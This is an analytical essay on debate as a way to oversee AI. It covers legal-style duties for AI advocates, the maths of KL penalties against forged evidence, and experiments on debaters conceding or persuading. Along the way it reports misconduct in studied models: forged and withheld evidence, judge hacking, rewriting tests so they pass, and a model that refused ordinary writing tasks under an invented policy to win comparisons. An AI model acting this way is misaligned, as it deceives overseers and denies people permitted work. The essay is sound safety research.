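Consultancy is much like an ex parte hearing, but without the duty to disclose adverse facts. In one of Michael and colleagues' consultancies, the judge had to decide why a spy called Pashkov sold weapons to some Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted them as scapegoats. The consultant argued that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans, and had a real line in which Pashkov says something close to that. The judge asked what evidence someone would use for the other answer. The consultant said the only evidence that came to mind was the Cubans' arrest, and left out a line about a stolen car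 containing an invoice for the ammunition. A language model debating the same question used that line to argue that Pashkov had framed them. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, while suspecting that the consultant might be hiding something.

In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Certifying quotations doesn't help here, because the consultant never quotes the missing evidence.

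An opponent reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In 46% of the debates that ended with the wrong answer, the debater with the correct answer failed to present important evidence when it was needed. This is a reason to require more disclosure from debaters than from lawyers. The captain's advocate would then have to say something like "the log does contain a request for repairs, but a mate may have written it without telling him". With the earlier numbers, the judge would give "no" a probability of 25% even if the opponent had overlooked the request. The advocate could still argue the captain's side, but the case would be weaker.

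A duty to disclose everything would be unworkable. A long record may contain dozens of inconvenient lines, and Kenton and colleagues limited their critics to between 50 and 150 words. A narrower duty, modeled on the lawyers' rule on precedent, could require a debater to mention the most damaging piece of evidence it knows of that nobody has yet mentioned. Even this would be hard to enforce. A program can find a forged quotation by searching the log, but deciding which omission matters most requires understanding the case. An advocate can always disclose something harmless instead, roughly as the consultant in the Pashkov story did.

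### When the advocate has to concede

The final requirement is to concede when there is no case, and whether advocacy survives it depends on what "no case" means.

It could mean that the advocate has nothing reasonable to say for its side. Model Rule 3.1, which the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.1. Meritorious claims and contentions* adopts, sets this kind of test by barring a lawyer from asserting or disputing a point without a basis in law and fact that is "not frivolous". The captain's advocate passes, because the letter is a real reason to doubt that he knew about the damage. The advocate would have to concede if there were no letter and the log recorded the captain inspecting the damage himself.

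Or it could mean that the advocate thinks the other side is right. On that reading, the captain's advocate concedes at once, with or without the letter, because it would answer "yes" outside the debate. An advocate could never argue for a side it disbelieves. The judge would learn what the advocate thinks but never hear the best argument for "no", and if the advocate is wrong, nobody is left to point it out.

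Kenton and colleagues' two critic prompts differ on what the critic must do when it finds no error that changes the outcome. If it thinks the solution is wrong, its instructions are nearly identical under both prompts. It must find the one error that changes the outcome and explain it clearly enough for the judge to follow. If it finds no such error, the "Honest Broker", whose "primary duty is to the truth", must state that it has reviewed the solution and found no material flaws. It is also told that misleading the judge would be a direct failure of its role. The "Incentive-Aligned" critic must never suggest that the solution is correct, on the grounds that mistakes are hard to isolate and it may have missed one. It is asked to point the judge to the part of the solution that most needs checking.

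The second prompt is more honest than it looks. "Look carefully at step four" can be good advice even from a critic that has found no error, and it involves no false statement or claim of certainty. A critic following the prompt could meet the first four requirements, although the prompt doesn't expressly forbid inventing a flaw. The critic falls short of the fifth if its own failed search counts as damaging evidence. It would be useful to the judge to know that a stronger model looked for a mistake and found none, but the prompt tells the critic to withhold this. The excuse that the critic may have missed something is also weaker if it has solved the problem independently and got the same answer, and the prompt makes no exception for that case.

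The "Honest Broker" does give the judge this information, but by vouching for the solution. "I have reviewed the solution and found no material flaws" rests on the critic's own authority, and Rule 3.4 keeps statements of that kind out of a trial. Since a single model played both proposer and critic in these experiments, the critic's assurance may be unreliable on the problems where the proposer went wrong, because the critic is liable to make the same mistake and confirm it.

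The "Incentive-Aligned" prompt is a better starting point for an honest advocate than the "Honest Broker" prompt. It needs an explicit ban on inventing flaws, and perhaps permission to admit, if the judge asks, that the critic found no error. With those additions, the critic could keep arguing where the "Honest Broker" prompt would require it to stop.

### The defence attorney

Kenton and colleagues compare their critic to a defence attorney who argues the client's case regardless of guilt, and they set no such limits on what the critic may say. They want the proposer's solution to face the strongest attack available, and they would count the protocol as working correctly even if the critic lied.

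A real defence attorney may not lie to the court. The comments to Rule 3.3 state that its duties apply to all lawyers, including criminal defence counsel. A defence lawyer who made up quotations would break both that rule and Rule 3.4. The comparison supports a critic that argues relentlessly against solutions it believes correct, but not one that fabricates.

Criminal defence lawyers get some extra latitude. Under Rule 3.1, a defence lawyer with no positive case may still make the prosecution prove every element of the charge. A defence lawyer must also let the accused testify unless he knows that the testimony will be false, whereas other lawyers may refuse to offer testimony they reasonably believe to be false. Some courts require the lawyer to let the accused give a narrative even when the lawyer knows it will be false, which the Model Rules do not permit, according to *False Testimony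 in Criminal Cases*. These exceptions exist to protect a person on trial, and a critic in debate training has no client whose rights could justify them.

The case for letting the critic lie doesn't depend on the comparison. A lie that the judge sees through does little harm, and may even teach the proposer to write solutions that hold up against false accusations. But if the judge believes the lie, a correct solution earns a low reward and training pushes the proposer away from it. So the argument relies on a judge that catches most lies, but debate training is for situations in which the judge is weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues write that their own critic's attempts to hack the judge do not "necessarily inspire confidence", and suggest that different protocols or extra rules in the judge's prompt might help.

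The defence lawyer's right to demand proof would be useful to an honest debater, but it fits Kenton and colleagues' format badly. In a criminal trial, the defence can win by showing that the prosecution has not proved its case. Kenton and colleagues' judge decides only whether the final answer is correct, so a critic that honestly shows step four to be unjustified has not shown that it should win. The captain's advocate has the same difficulty, because "the log doesn't prove that he knew" may be true and worth hearing, but it doesn't establish that he did not know.

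An advocate has more room for this kind of argument when the judge reports probabilities. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-two logarithm of the judge's final probability for its side. Raising the judge's probability for "no" from 5% to 25% gains an advocate about 2.3 points, the same as raising it from 20% to 100%, so a modest, honest doubt is worth raising even in a debate the advocate expects to lose. A failed lie can lose many points under the same formula. The debater who invented a second woman on the balcony was at 33% one round before the end, which would have scored about −1.6, but finished at 1% and scored −6.6. If the judge had believed the story, however, the debater would have scored close to zero, the best possible result.

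## What does a KL penalty preserve when the reference must advocate?

Rules about what an advocate may say are of little use if training rewards breaking them and nobody catches the violation. A KL penalty can discourage even a forgery that fools the judge. A short calculation shows how strongly, assuming that training continues until the model can't improve any further. The worked examples are original calculations with invented numbers, not experimental results.

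### The objective and its optimum

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective. Training looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In a debate, x is the prompt, which contains the question, the assigned side and the debate so far, and y is the speech the debater writes in reply. The reward r(x, y) might be the share of the judge's votes that the speech wins, and E is the average over speeches that the model being trained would write. π(y|x) is the probability that this model writes y given x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference does. The developer chooses β, the weight of the penalty. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the same speeches, where log is the natural logarithm. If a speech is 100 times more likely under the model being trained than under the reference,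 its log ratio is about 4.6.

The best possible model has a simple form:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the equation for π_ref and substituting the result into the objective cancels the reward and leaves β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes the result as the original model tilted exponentially by the reward.

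For two kinds of speech, a and b, each with a fixed reward, Z(x) drops out:

odds of a against b in π\* = odds of a against b in π_ref × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The trained model's odds of producing one kind of speech rather than another are therefore the reference's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on how much more reward the first kind earns and how small β is.

### Whether the model takes the side

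Suppose the reference, when told to argue that the captain did not know, does so once in a thousand attempts and otherwise declines. Arguing gets a reward 0.3 higher than declining, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of arguing by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, which raises them from 1:999 to about 20:999. The trained model argues about 2% of the time. If the reference instead argues with probability 0.9, the same factor raises the odds from 9:1 to about 181:1, and the trained model argues over 99% of the time.

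A lighter penalty would also get the reluctant model to argue. At β = 0.02 the factor is exp(15), about 3.3 million, and the model almost never declines. But the same β also applies to everything the model says after it accepts.

The chain rule for KL divergence separates the two effects. Every response either argues the side or declines it, so the total penalty splits exactly:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(whether the model argues) + average KL(what it says, given that choice)

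The average in the last term is weighted by the trained model's own rates of arguing and declining. If the model always argues and the reference argues once in a thousand attempts, the first term is log 1,000, or 6.9. Multiplying by a β of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.69, which is more than the 0.3 reward for arguing. With the willing reference, the first term is 0.11 and the penalty is about 0.01.

For an advocate that has accepted its side, the last term compares its speeches with those the reference would write *after being told to argue "no" and agreeing to*. The reference's answers to plain questions don't affect this term, so its honesty in those answers doesn't determine what the term protects. Two references could both tell any user that the captain knew, and agree on every other plain question, while one forged evidence in half its speeches for "no" and the other never did. How heavily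 the term penalized an advocate for forging evidence would depend on which reference the developer chose.

A model can behave very differently under different prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It accepted none of them without a system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), but accepted 76.1% when a malicious system prompt told it to comply. The study tested harmfulness rather than forged evidence, but anyone who tested the model only without a system prompt would have missed this behaviour completely.

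Programs usually calculate the penalty for each token (a word or part of a word), and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the reward normally arrives only at the end of the response. Most of the penalty for accepting the side therefore comes from the first few words, where "The captain's own letter" differs from "I can't argue that". Likewise, most of the penalty for a forgery comes from where it begins. After "The log records that the repairs were", the word "finished" is likely under either model and adds almost nothing to the penalty.

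### What it says once it has the side

Suppose the reference forges evidence in 1% of its speeches for "no", and a forged speech gets 0.2 more reward than a fair one. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of forgery by exp(2), about 7.4, so the trained model forges evidence in about 7% of these speeches. At β = 0.02, training multiplies the odds by exp(10), about 22,000, and the model forges evidence in over 99% of them.

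The table shows both cases. The reward is 0.3 higher for a fair speech than for declining, and 0.5 higher for a forged one. Each cell gives the rounded percentages of attempts in which the trained model declines, argues fairly and forges.

| Reference model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.042 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the side 0.1% of the time, forges in 1% of its speeches | 98 / 2 / 0.1 | 27 / 34 / 40 | 0 / 0.4 / 99.6 |
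| Accepts 90% of the time, forges in 1% | 0.5 / 93 / 7 | 0 / 46 / 54 | 0 / 0.4 / 99.6 |
| Accepts 90% of the time, forges in 0.01% | 0.5 / 99.4 / 0.1 | 0 / 99 / 1 | 0 / 31 / 69 |

With the reluctant reference, the model argues fairly at most about 34% of the time, whatever the value of β. Getting the model to debate at all with this reference requires a very small β, so a developer who picks it because it refuses to say anything it disbelieves may end up with more forgery than one who picks a willing advocate.

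The last row is much better, but it still fails at β = 0.02. How small a rate of forgery is small enough depends on the largest advantage the judge could give. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, training to the optimum can multiply the odds of any kind of speech by at most

exp((r_max − r_min)/β)

With rewards from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000. To guarantee that the trained model forges in less than 1% of speeches, however gullible the judge is, the reference would have to forge in less than about one in 2.2 million. Nobody could confirm such a rate by reading samples. At β = 0.02 the limit is about 5 × 10²¹, which gives no practical protection.

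The exception is an output to which the reference gives a probability of exactly zero. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the penalty for any such output is infinite, so training to the optimum can never introduce it. But language models seldom give any passage zero probability, so this does little to prevent forgery unless the developer blocks the words outright.

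The KL penalty also preserves the reference's bad habits. If the reference sometimes forges, the optimal policy still does too. If forgeries earn 0.2 less than fair speeches because the opponent exposes them, the forgery rate at β = 0.1 falls from 1% to about 0.14% and stays there. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the same trade-off more generally, noting that a model near its optimum under a KL penalty has to give up some average return to make bad outputs rarer.

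The KL penalty also protects prohibitions much better than duties. Suppose the reference volunteers the repair request in 30% of its speeches for "no", and the judge gives those speeches 0.2 less reward. At β = 0.1, the trained model volunteers it in about 5% of speeches. Never volunteering it would add only log(1/0.7), or 0.36, to the divergence, while forging evidence in every speech would add 4.6 if the reference forges in 1%. The developer would need a reference that discloses the request 99% of the time to protect disclosure as firmly as the ban on forgery.

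This is partly due to the direction of the comparison. The usual penalty averages over the trained model's outputs, so it most heavily penalises new behaviour that the reference rarely showed. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference's outputs and grows without limit as the trained model abandons something the reference did. Forward KL might therefore be suited to preserving the duty to disclose, with the usual penalty kept to discourage forgery.

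### A reference built from debate transcripts

The numbers in the captain's case are invented, but one published experiment used a reference trained to advocate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael built it for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They started with a version of Llama3-8B-Instruct whose context window could fit a whole short story, and fine-tuned it to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. Human debaters wrote 564 of the speeches, in 97 debates picked at random from Michael and colleagues' collection. The other 2,010 came from GPT-4-Turbo debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiments. The researchers also mixed in 1,716 ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the model's general abilities.

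The paper calls its reference "the pre-trained policy". This probably means the model fine-tuned on transcripts, because each round of debate training began from that model and this method usually uses the starting model as the reference.

This reference has no trouble taking a side, since it learned from people and models arguing assigned sides. How honestly it argues is less certain, because honesty played no part in choosing the speeches. The GPT-4-Turbo speeches came from the best-performing configuration, which wrote 32 candidates for each speech and kept one. This kind of selection favours whatever persuades. If a misleading device appeared in 1% of the candidates and always won selection, it would appear in 27% of the speeches kept. Nearly four-fifths of the debate speeches that the reference imitated had been selected this way before any KL penalty applied.

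The prompts set few limits either. They named the answer to defend and described each debater as aiming to win and as supporting every statement with evidence and logical reasoning. A program checked quotations, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, but the prompts didn't rule out false statements about the story in the debaters' own words.

Arnesen and colleagues trained the model with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. At each turn, one debater wrote two speeches *for the same side*, and each speech was rewarded according to the judge's confidence in that side at the end of the debate. The model therefore learned which speech for "no" was better, not whether to argue "no" or "yes". In terms of the chain rule, training acted almost entirely on what the advocate said after accepting its side.

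When asked which of two answers it would rather defend, the fine-tuned model chose the correct one 66% of the time. Because training drew speeches from both sides of each question, about half of the comparisons must have concerned speeches for the answer the model would not have chosen.

The weight of the penalty looks heavy at β = 0.5, but a second number in the loss matters as much. For two speeches y₀ and y₁ with rewards r₀ and r₁, the loss first turns the judge's confidence into a target probability that y₀ is better:

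target = σ(γ · (r₀ − r₁))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ is a scale that the researchers set to 7. The model's own preference is

σ(β · [log(π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁))])

The loss is smallest when the two match, leaving aside a small extra term, with a weight of 0.005, that encourages the model to imitate the better speech. Setting the expressions inside σ equal gives

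π(y₀)/π(y₁) = π_ref(y₀)/π_ref(y₁) × exp(γ · (r₀ − r₁)/β)

With γ = 7 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 14 times the difference in the judge's confidence. If a speech takes the judge from no confidence to complete confidence, training can multiply its odds by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The standard objective would apply the same pressure with a β of about 0.07. The researchers set γ to 10 for consultants, which raises the limit to e²⁰, or about 485 million.

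Few speeches move a judge that far. At the optimum, a gain of 0.2 in confidence multiplies the odds by 16, which would raise a misleading device from 1% of the reference's speeches to 14% after training. Training probably stopped short of the optimum, since it used about 15,000 pairs and adjusted only a limited set of added weights. The trained debaters also quoted the story more, so tricks were not the only thing training encouraged. Still, the penalty left ample room for tricks, and the reference was not built to exclude them.

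### What penalties have and have not prevented

Recent experiments differ on how well KL penalties stop reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, which ran a test function that the model could write itself, so a function that tested nothing earned full marks. Without a penalty, the model wrote such a function alongside a wrong solution in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that expressly forbade hacking. With an ordinary KL penalty of weight 0.05, the hacking disappeared under all four prompts tested, but the model learned little. Under the training prompt, 40.7% of its solutions were correct, compared with 38.0% before training and 45.4% after training without a penalty. Accuracy varied a good deal between runs, so the exact share of the gain lost to the penalty is uncertain.

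Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the opposite with a judge in place of a grader. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on rewards from a judge that scored its answers without reasoning first, and used a stronger model to score the same answers as a check. The model's reward from the judge rose while the stronger model's scores fell. All the runs hacked the judge in much the same way, with or without a KL penalty, at weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

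The formula suggests a reason for the difference. Before training, Zhao and colleagues' model never used the trick with the test function, so the formula was multiplying a probability very close to zero. A judge that favors confident or flattering prose rewards habits the reference already has. Debate looks more like this second case, because nearly every rhetorical device that might sway a judge appears somewhere in the reference's speeches. Forged documents may be rare enough for a penalty to stop, but emphasis, selective quotation and unearned certainty are too common.

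The strength of a KL penalty also depends on the training algorithm, so the penalty's nominal weight, β, is by itself a poor guide to how tightly a model is held to its reference. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, which generates several answers to each prompt and divides their rewards by the spread of rewards within the group. The effective weight of the penalty is then β multiplied by that spread. If eight answers typically differ by half a point on the judge's scale of 0 to 9, a β of 0.1 has the effect of 0.05, and one extra point can multiply an answer's odds by e²⁰. The penalty weakens further as the answers become more alike.

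*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) finds that a KL penalty towards the original model also fails to preserve coverage, meaning how much probability a model retains on good responses that the original model could produce. The penalty fails because it has to be weak for the model to improve much. The paper instead resets the reference at intervals to the latest version of the model, which lets training continue to the optimum while preserving coverage, provided that each stage is solved accurately enough. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also reports a benefit from resets, which led training to regions where the reward was more accurate. Its own method of penalising steep gradients did better than a KL penalty and prevented judge hacking on mathematics problems.

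Resetting an honest reference is dangerous because each reset accepts whatever the advocate has learned so far as the new standard. In the earlier example, a forgery starts at 1% of speeches and gains 0.2, with β = 0.1. It appears in 7% of speeches after the first stage, 36% after the second, 80% after the third and over 99% after the fifth. Five stages at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one stage at β = 0.02. If the judge's errors become rarer during the process, as the gradient study gives reason to hope, the gain from forging may shrink before forgery becomes that common. A developer who resets the reference is therefore relying on the judge for honesty instead of the original reference.

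### One reference, several, or a penalty on the proposer alone

The simplest arrangement uses one frozen model for both plain questions and assigned sides. That model must answer truthfully and argue scrupulously. Fine-tuning on carefully chosen debate transcripts might produce one, but it could also change the model's answers to plain questions, and the penalty would then preserve that change.

A *role-conditioned reference* removes that conflict by using a different standard for each role. The program already has a record of who is speaking, so it can compare plain answers with the original model and advocates' speeches with a second model trained to argue within limits. Another version avoids training a second model by using one frozen model with two prompts. The advocate's prompt is "argue that the captain did not know", but the program calculates the reference's probabilities under a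 longer prompt, which adds that the speaker must quote only real documents and must not deny what is in the log. If that addition cut the reference's forgery rate from 1% to 0.01%, forgery at β = 0.1 would fall from 7% of the trained advocate's speeches to 0.1%, as in the last row of the table.

An instruction probably can't do that much. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2% of them. A reference that habitually forges would probably still do so sometimes under the stricter prompt, so a separately trained advocate would be safer.

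In the same work, Zhao and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a role-conditioned reference. They applied a KL penalty under the model's default prompt but not under the prompt used for training. They first tried this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, and taught Qwen3-4B to hack programming tests. Without the penalty, the model hacked 69.0% of the time under the training prompt and 69.5% under other prompts. With the penalty, the figures were 74.2% and 10.7%. The penalty largely preserved the model's behaviour under the default prompt and under many prompts it never covered, but it did not reduce hacking under the training prompt.

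With reinforcement learning, the same arrangement also stopped nearly all hacking under the training prompt. The model hacked the flawed grader in 0.2% of answers, and 44.2% of its solutions were correct, so it avoided most of the accuracy loss that an ordinary penalty had caused. The researchers suspect that the anchor made hacking too rare to be discovered and rewarded during reinforcement learning, whereas imitation teaches it directly.

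Expecting this in debate would be optimistic. The training prompt in the reinforcement learning experiment cast the model as a programmer, which is close to its normal job. In the researchers' wider tests on Qwen3-4B, the more a prompt shifted the model's internal state away from its default, the more the behaviour learned under that prompt stayed confined to it (correlation 0.72). An instruction to win for an assigned side may be a large shift. An anchor on plain answers could then leave the model's conduct as an advocate almost unchanged, as it did with imitation. The anchor seems well worth having for plain answers, but the model needs a separate standard for how it argues as an advocate.

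Another option is to penalise only part of the divergence. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for problems with several correct solutions. Its penalty compares only the correct answers of the trained model and the reference, so the trained model is free to become correct more often. In a controlled test, this preserved a wider variety of correct solutions at high accuracy, while the ordinary penalties either lowered accuracy or let the model drift further from the reference's mix of correct solutions.

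The same idea would suit an advocate. The developer could drop the part of the penalty that concerns whether the model argues and keep the part that concerns how it argues. With the reluctant reference from the table, the trained model would then take its side almost every time and forge in only 7% of its speeches at β = 0.1. To do this, the program could supply a fixed opening, such as "The case for 'no' is as follows", and apply the penalty only to the text after it. However, the reluctant reference may be a poor standard, because a model that agrees to argue once in a thousand attempts has hardly any established way of arguing. What it writes after a forced opening may not resemble what a careful advocate would say.

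A third arrangement applies the KL penalty to the proposer but not to the critic. It fits the view that only the proposer's answer matters after training. The proposer picks its own answer, so an ordinary honest model can serve as its reference without having to advocate, at least for its opening answer. But in the longer of Kenton and colleagues' two debate formats, the proposer speaks again after the critic and is prompted to try its hardest to argue against the critique, whether or not the critique is right, which makes the proposer an advocate too.

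Without a KL penalty, the critic's optimum is whatever speech the judge rewards most. In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, which had no KL penalty, a model trained against a judge that reasoned before scoring learned to refuse ordinary writing tasks, invent a usage policy that banned them, and praise its own refusal. This won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public test of creative writing, because the judge accepted these claims. A critic trained without a penalty could likewise drive the proposer away from sound answers, even if the proposer itself had a penalty. Kenton and colleagues used word limits and report no KL penalty, so their results are not evidence for or against one.

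One could also do the reverse and penalize the critic heavily and the proposer lightly. As the critic's β grows, the critic stays closer to the reference, and in the limit it is frozen, so training never changes it. Researchers disagree about whether a frozen critic is good enough. Arcadia Alignment tested this without training, by generating many answers and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. Over 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, selecting critiques as well as answers improved accuracy negligibly. The group does not consider this conclusive, because the questions may have been too easy and the selection too weak. In preliminary training runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without an opponent, and sometimes did worse. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

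If they are right, the critic needs enough freedom to improve, and the developer has to decide what the critic may do with that freedom. When one model plays both roles, as theirs did, this decision is easier only in that the program can still apply a different β and a different reference to each turn. Separate weights would let the two roles differ more but would use more memory.

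## How useful are a model's arguments for a side it does not believe?

If a reference model won't argue its assigned side, the KL penalty preserves little of value, so a developer first needs to know whether a candidate will argue at all. Older models often refused to argue for a wrong answer. When Khan and colleagues tried debates on exam questions and mathematics problems, the debater with the wrong answer often conceded or admitted to errors it had slipped into its own solution. They attributed this to training that rewards honesty, and rewriting the prompts did not fix it. They recommended debates about long stories partly because a story contains quotations that can support a plausible wrong answer. Even with stories, rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt made it concede on another 3% of the questions.

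Concessions make a debate format look better than it is. If the debater with the wrong answer always concedes, the judge always picks the right one. Khan and colleagues point out that this is useless when nobody, including the model, knows the correct answers. A concession only reveals the model's opinion, which the developer could have learned by asking. When that opinion is mistaken, the model concedes the true side and the judge never hears a case for it.

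Some refusals to argue an assigned side have nothing to do with belief. In *InspireDebate* (2025), which used small open models as debaters, the models refused mainly on sensitive topics. For example, a Llama model declined to argue for abandoning marriage. Versions of the same models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, largely stopped refusing.

### How often newer models concede

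Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured concessions in a setting close to consultancy. People answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor. The advisor was usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, with a prompt that told it which answer to argue for and explicitly allowed it to say false things.

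The models conceded in 8.0% of the conversations where they were assigned the false answer, and in 1 of the 1,467 where they were assigned the true one. A separate check found that the model never really argued its side in 5.4% of conversations with false answers and 1.5% of those with true ones. Among people who began by disagreeing, the models persuaded 71% when they held their position and 8% when they conceded.

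Nearly half of the concessions came from a single question about a sourdough starter that doubles every day. The model had to argue that the starter reached half its day-ten size on day five, when the answer is day nine, and it conceded in 54% of those conversations. Eleven of the 30 questions produced no concessions. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, but the researchers had already removed the worst questions. On the questions they kept, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of its false-side conversations. Human persuaders with the same instructions conceded in 6.4% of their conversations, counting both sides.

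At least one recent model will reliably argue a side it would reject if asked. But in the study by Jones and colleagues, models made false statements in 94% of the conversations where they had the false answer, compared with 7% where they had the true one. Persuaders, human or model, misled people using only true statements in 1.4% of conversations. The prompt permitted falsehoods, and when a question has a provable answer, few true statements help the wrong side, so an advocate under stricter rules might behave much better. But a developer who chose GPT-5 as a reference because it never concedes, and kept a similar prompt, would anchor the trained model to an advocate that makes false statements in nearly every speech for a false answer.

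### Does disbelief make an argument less persuasive?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They used 250 moral scenarios and 50 contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In one scenario, a scientist realises that the military will probably use an invention for mass destruction and has to decide whether to keep working on it.

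The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Before any debate, each model had to take a clear position on every question in no more than 50 words. The researchers measured belief by repeating and rewording the questions, and kept the 145 that all four models answered consistently.

Carro and colleagues consider the method weak. It tests only whether an answer is stable, while one account of belief that they discuss also requires accuracy, which nobody can check on a question with no agreed answer. The prompt ruled out neutral replies, so a model with no real view still had to choose an answer and could have chosen the same one every time.

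Every pair of models then debated every question, with each model taking both sides. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and the judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers scored persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. They gave each model one rating for arguing sides it believed and another for arguing sides it didn't. All four models were rated higher when they argued for what they believed, and the same was true in consultancy.

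Some models lost more persuasiveness than others when they argued against their beliefs. When debaters spoke in turn, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were almost equally persuasive on sides they believed, but o3 was well ahead overall because its persuasiveness fell less on sides it did not believe. Arguing for a rejected side therefore seems to be partly a separate skill, and a developer cannot infer how well a model does it from how well the model defends its own opinions.

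A second comparison gave the opposite result. The researchers showed GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the side that model believed and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the writing model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. It also tended to find them more aggressive.

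Both results can be true because Haiku judged which position was right, while GPT-5-chat judged which argument was better made. A lawyer with a bad case can write the better brief and still lose. The captain's advocate has to explain away a repair request, so its speech may be fuller and more carefully argued than that of an opponent who only needs to quote the log. Carro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that lying takes effort and produces more elaborate stories, but they doubt that findings about human liars apply to language models.

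Haiku's verdicts also complicate the first result. Across repeated debates on the same question, with different debaters, it picked the same position 77.7% of the time in consultancy, 85.9% when debaters spoke in turn and 84.5% when they spoke simultaneously. This measure counts whichever position won more often, so even a judge choosing at random would score about 64%, 61% and 58% in those three formats. Haiku scored well above that, so the question affected its verdicts more than who was arguing. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's own beliefs probably played a substantial part.

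The debaters' beliefs may have had less influence than the Elo ratings suggest. Keeping only questions that all four models answered consistently probably favoured easy ones, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications he doesn't have. On a question like that, a debater arguing against its belief is also arguing for the worse side, to a judge that already rejects that side.

A cleaner test would keep the side fixed and compare a debater who believes it with one who doesn't. Jones and colleagues came close to this with human persuaders, who answered all the questions before the researchers randomly assigned them a side. In the last conversation of each session, the persuaders won 50% of the time when arguing for their own answer and 48% when arguing against it. Whether the side was true mattered far more. They won 65% of the time with a true answer and 33% with a false one.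 If language models are similar, a debater's chance of winning depends little on whether it believes its side and much more on how strong its case is, as it should in a debate. However, these people were often wrong about the questions, so the result may not apply to a model arguing against something it knows well.

### What models choose when they know the judge

Carro and colleagues tested whether letting debaters pick their own sides keeps them from arguing against their beliefs. They described to each model a judge whose character they had designed to clash with the model's measured belief, then asked the model to choose which position to defend. For a model that put duty ahead of retribution, for instance, they described a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

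The models frequently switched to the side the judge would prefer, but they rarely departed from their measured beliefs when the researchers gave no description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent.

The debater chose this position to win, since the prompt said the goal was to convince the judge. So a debater can argue for something it disbelieves even when nobody assigns it a side. A judge who knows that a debater chose its own position still shouldn't assume the debater believes it.

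### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without forced advocacy. A proposer answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic was free to agree or disagree with the answer. The judge saw the problem and the answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the same judge also heard the proposer defend its answer without a critic.

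They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. This penalises a judge that accepts every answer. If 60% of the answers are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 37.5 out of 100.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
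| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges improved mostly by rejecting more wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected few additional correct ones. A useful critic might, for example, supply an input on which a program fails, which the judge can then test. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening speech, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

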